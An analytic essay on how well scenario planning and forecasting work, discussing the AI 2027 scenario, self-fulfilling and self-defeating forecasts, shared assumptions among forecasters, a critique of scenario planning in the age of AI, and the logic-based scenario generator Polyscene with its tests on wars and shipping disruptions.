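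Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, found that a short course on avoiding common biases improved accuracy in forecasting tournaments by 6 to 11%. They measured accuracy with Brier scores, which are based on the squared gap between a forecast and what happened, so lower scores are better. In the simplest version, if an event occurs, a forecast of 80% scores 0.04 and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25. This is good evidence that people can learn to forecast better, but it doesn't show how much writing scenarios contributes.

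Abdelwahed and colleagues say a 2023 review of earlier reviews found mixed evidence that scenario planning counters biases such as tunnel vision.

Framing bias, confidence, choices and forecasts are all easier to measure than whether an organisation ended up better off. fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy* describes the purpose of foresight, which includes scenarios, as improving planning in the present. By that standard, a set of scenarios that predicted nothing correctly could still be useful. But testing directly whether scenarios help would mean comparing many organisations over many years, and luck would still affect the results. Shell's success in 1973 is a single case, and the account of it comes from the man who led the work.

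A government could run a cheaper test by giving half of a group of similar departments a scenario exercise and letting the others plan as usual. Reviewers who didn't know which departments had done the exercise could then judge how well each plan would work under the same set of surprises. This would not measure real results, but it would come closer than asking participants whether they found the workshop useful.

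### When readers take a story for a forecast

Many readers mistook the title of *AI 2027* for its authors' median forecast, and the narrative format makes such mistakes hard to avoid. The AI Futures Project points out that a story has to follow one path, and it would be awkward to write that the United States nationalises AGI "with 38% probability". Readers therefore can't tell which events the authors are confident about, or which ones the conclusion depends on.

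Scenarios can also mislead the people who write them. The group warns that someone may become more confident after writing a detailed story while remaining confused about the parts the story skipped. It also cites the simulation heuristic, people's tendency to rate an event as more likely when they can easily imagine it.

The group responds by adding footnotes and supplementary material, asking outsiders for criticism, and writing several scenarios with different starting conditions. Outside criticism probably helps the most. Footnotes help careful readers, but far more people will see the title than read them. Extra scenarios stop readers from fixing on one story, but Tetlock's results suggest that readers may then overestimate how likely each one is. Putting the authors' probabilities next to each ending would be a simple improvement.

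Dates in a published scenario can also mislead because they stay the same when forecasters change their minds. Sarma and colleagues report that in late 2025 Kokotajlo's forecast moved from about 2027 to about 2030. A minister who had read only the scenario would not know that. Sarma and colleagues think the difference matters little for most decisions. That is true of a treaty that takes a decade to negotiate, but not of a two-year training programme.

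### Scenarios that change what they describe

Companies and governments respond to forecasts, and their responses can help make the forecasts come true. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, which began as an observation about progress in computer chips. The industry then used it as a baseline for its plans. Gordon Moore called it more or less self-fulfilling, because every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep pace.

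Optimistic AI forecasts can attract money and talent in the same way, and so speed up the progress they predict. *AI 2027* could also encourage the race it warns about. In the scenario, OpenBrain's lead over its Chinese rival is so small that an American official might conclude that slowing down is too dangerous, while a Chinese official might conclude that China needs to catch up. The race ending and *AI 2040* both make clear that the intended message is the opposite. It would be hard to tell which lesson officials took from *AI 2027*, because American and Chinese companies were already competing when it appeared.

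Warnings can also prompt precautions that make the predicted disaster less likely. Suppose a disaster has a 50% chance if nobody takes precautions, and each percentage point in a published forecast prompts precautions that lower the chance by half a point. Publishing a forecast of 50% would lower the chance to 25% and make the forecaster look alarmist. Only a forecast of about 33% would be accurate, because the precautions it prompted would lower the chance from 50% to about 33%.

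Forecasters can avoid this problem by publishing conditional estimates, such as a 50% chance of disaster if governments do nothing and 25% if they inspect every large data centre. Sarma and colleagues recommend this kind of forecast, which would also make grading fairer. A simple comparison with events would count a scenario as wrong if a government read it and then averted the disaster it predicted.

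### Different stories by like-minded authors

A set of scenarios can contain five very different endings and still reflect one group's assumptions. Several published sets of AI scenarios share advisers, and some combinations, such as fast progress with good international cooperation, are rare in all of them. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI companies also share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same mistakes.

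Agreement among experts is much less reassuring when they share sources. Suppose five experts each have a 30% chance of overlooking an important possibility. The chance that all five miss it is about 0.2% if they work independently, but could be as high as 30% if they all rely on the same report.

The AI Futures Project hopes to cover more possible futures by varying the starting conditions and branch points of its scenarios. Its members disagree widely about the danger of a race, but the same small group still decides which branches to write. Sarma and colleagues would bring in cognitive scientists, historians of technology and economists who work with data. These experts should write their own scenarios before reading the existing ones, since reviewers who start from an existing draft will mostly correct its details.

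### Has AI made scenario planning obsolete?

The management professor Stefan Michel argues in IMD's *Why the future of AI marks the end of scenario planning* (2023) that AI involves too many uncertainties for scenario planning. Michel lists 24 technologies that interact with AI, from quantum computing to autonomous vehicles, and uses ChatGPT to calculate that they can combine in 16,777,239 ways. The correct figure is 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, including the case in which none of them matters. Michel thinks the method works best with a single uncertainty, such as the price of oil.

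The large number of combinations doesn't prove much, because planners need stories only for those that would change what they do. The Centre for Future Generations made 512 combinations manageable by judging small groups of answers, and planners using Robust Decision Making can test a plan against millions of futures by computer. The number is also inflated because overlapping items, such as deep learning and advanced machine learning, are listed separately.

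Michel recommends learning by doing instead, through six steps: educate, embrace, execute, evolve, explore and evaluate. This is good advice for a publisher trying out a translation tool, since a failed trial does little harm and teaches something, but poor advice for a government worried about losing control of AI, because one failure could be permanent. Michel is right that a fixed set of scenarios goes out of date as AI changes, but that is a reason to revise the set more often.

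### Scenarios generated by computer

Computers could make scenarios easier to revise and produce futures a workshop would miss. Some researchers already draft scenarios with language models. Abdelwahed and colleagues object that these stories read smoothly but often contradict themselves or include invented facts. The studies they cite date from 2024 and 2025, so newer models may do better. Smooth writing is still a risk, because readers already find stories with plausible causes too convincing. A model trained on published scenarios may also omit the same possibilities.

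Polyscene, the program Abdelwahed and colleagues developed in 2026, does not use a language model. It treats writing scenarios as a logic problem:

1. An analyst lists the events that could happen, what each one requires and what it changes.
2. The analyst describes what each actor wants and chooses the facts that distinguish one ending from another.
3. A script sets the starting situation from news reports and other data.
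4. The analyst limits the number of events in a story, and the program finds one story for every ending it can reach.

The program rejects stories in which someone acts without a reason, events are unconnected, or the ending is what the organisation already expected. It doesn't rank the rest by likelihood, so familiar futures get no advantage.

Abdelwahed and colleagues tried it on possible wars among China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States. The six countries form 15 pairs, each either at war or at peace, which gives 2¹⁵, or 32,768, combinations. Starting from the situation on 1 January 2021 and allowing five events per story, the program found eight endings that included war. Five pairs of countries fought in at least one of these endings. By January 2026, three of those five pairs had fought in reality (Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States),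 and none of the other ten pairs had.

Someone who picked five pairs at random would have had about a 2% chance of including all three wars. But that standard is easy to beat, because anyone who followed the news in 2020 could have named most of these conflicts. The researchers also wrote up the test after the wars had happened, and they present it as an illustration. They counted even a two-day exchange of strikes as a war. Some of the stories were wrong about how events would unfold. In the one that ends with Russia attacking Ukraine, Ukraine first asks Iran for help and then threatens Russia.

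A second test covered disruption on four shipping routes. Polyscene's scenarios included ships diverting from the Suez Canal, as they did from December 2023, but missed the factory stoppages that followed, because those stoppages required more than five events. For Panama, the scenarios correctly included a diversion but gave the cause as a blocked canal, when it was actually drought. A company that had prepared for a blockage lasting days might have coped badly with a drought lasting months.

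Using Polyscene for AI would be harder. The researchers built their war model from an existing catalogue of political events, and they note that analysts must make many more choices when a subject has no such catalogue. Somebody would have to write rules for how companies, governments and AI systems behave, and experts disagree about those rules. But teams with different views could each write their own rules and compare the endings, which might reveal combinations that the published sets neglect. The teams would still miss anything that nobody thought to include. Polyscene had no rule for moving cargo by rail, so it couldn't produce the shipping company Maersk's use of rail in Panama.
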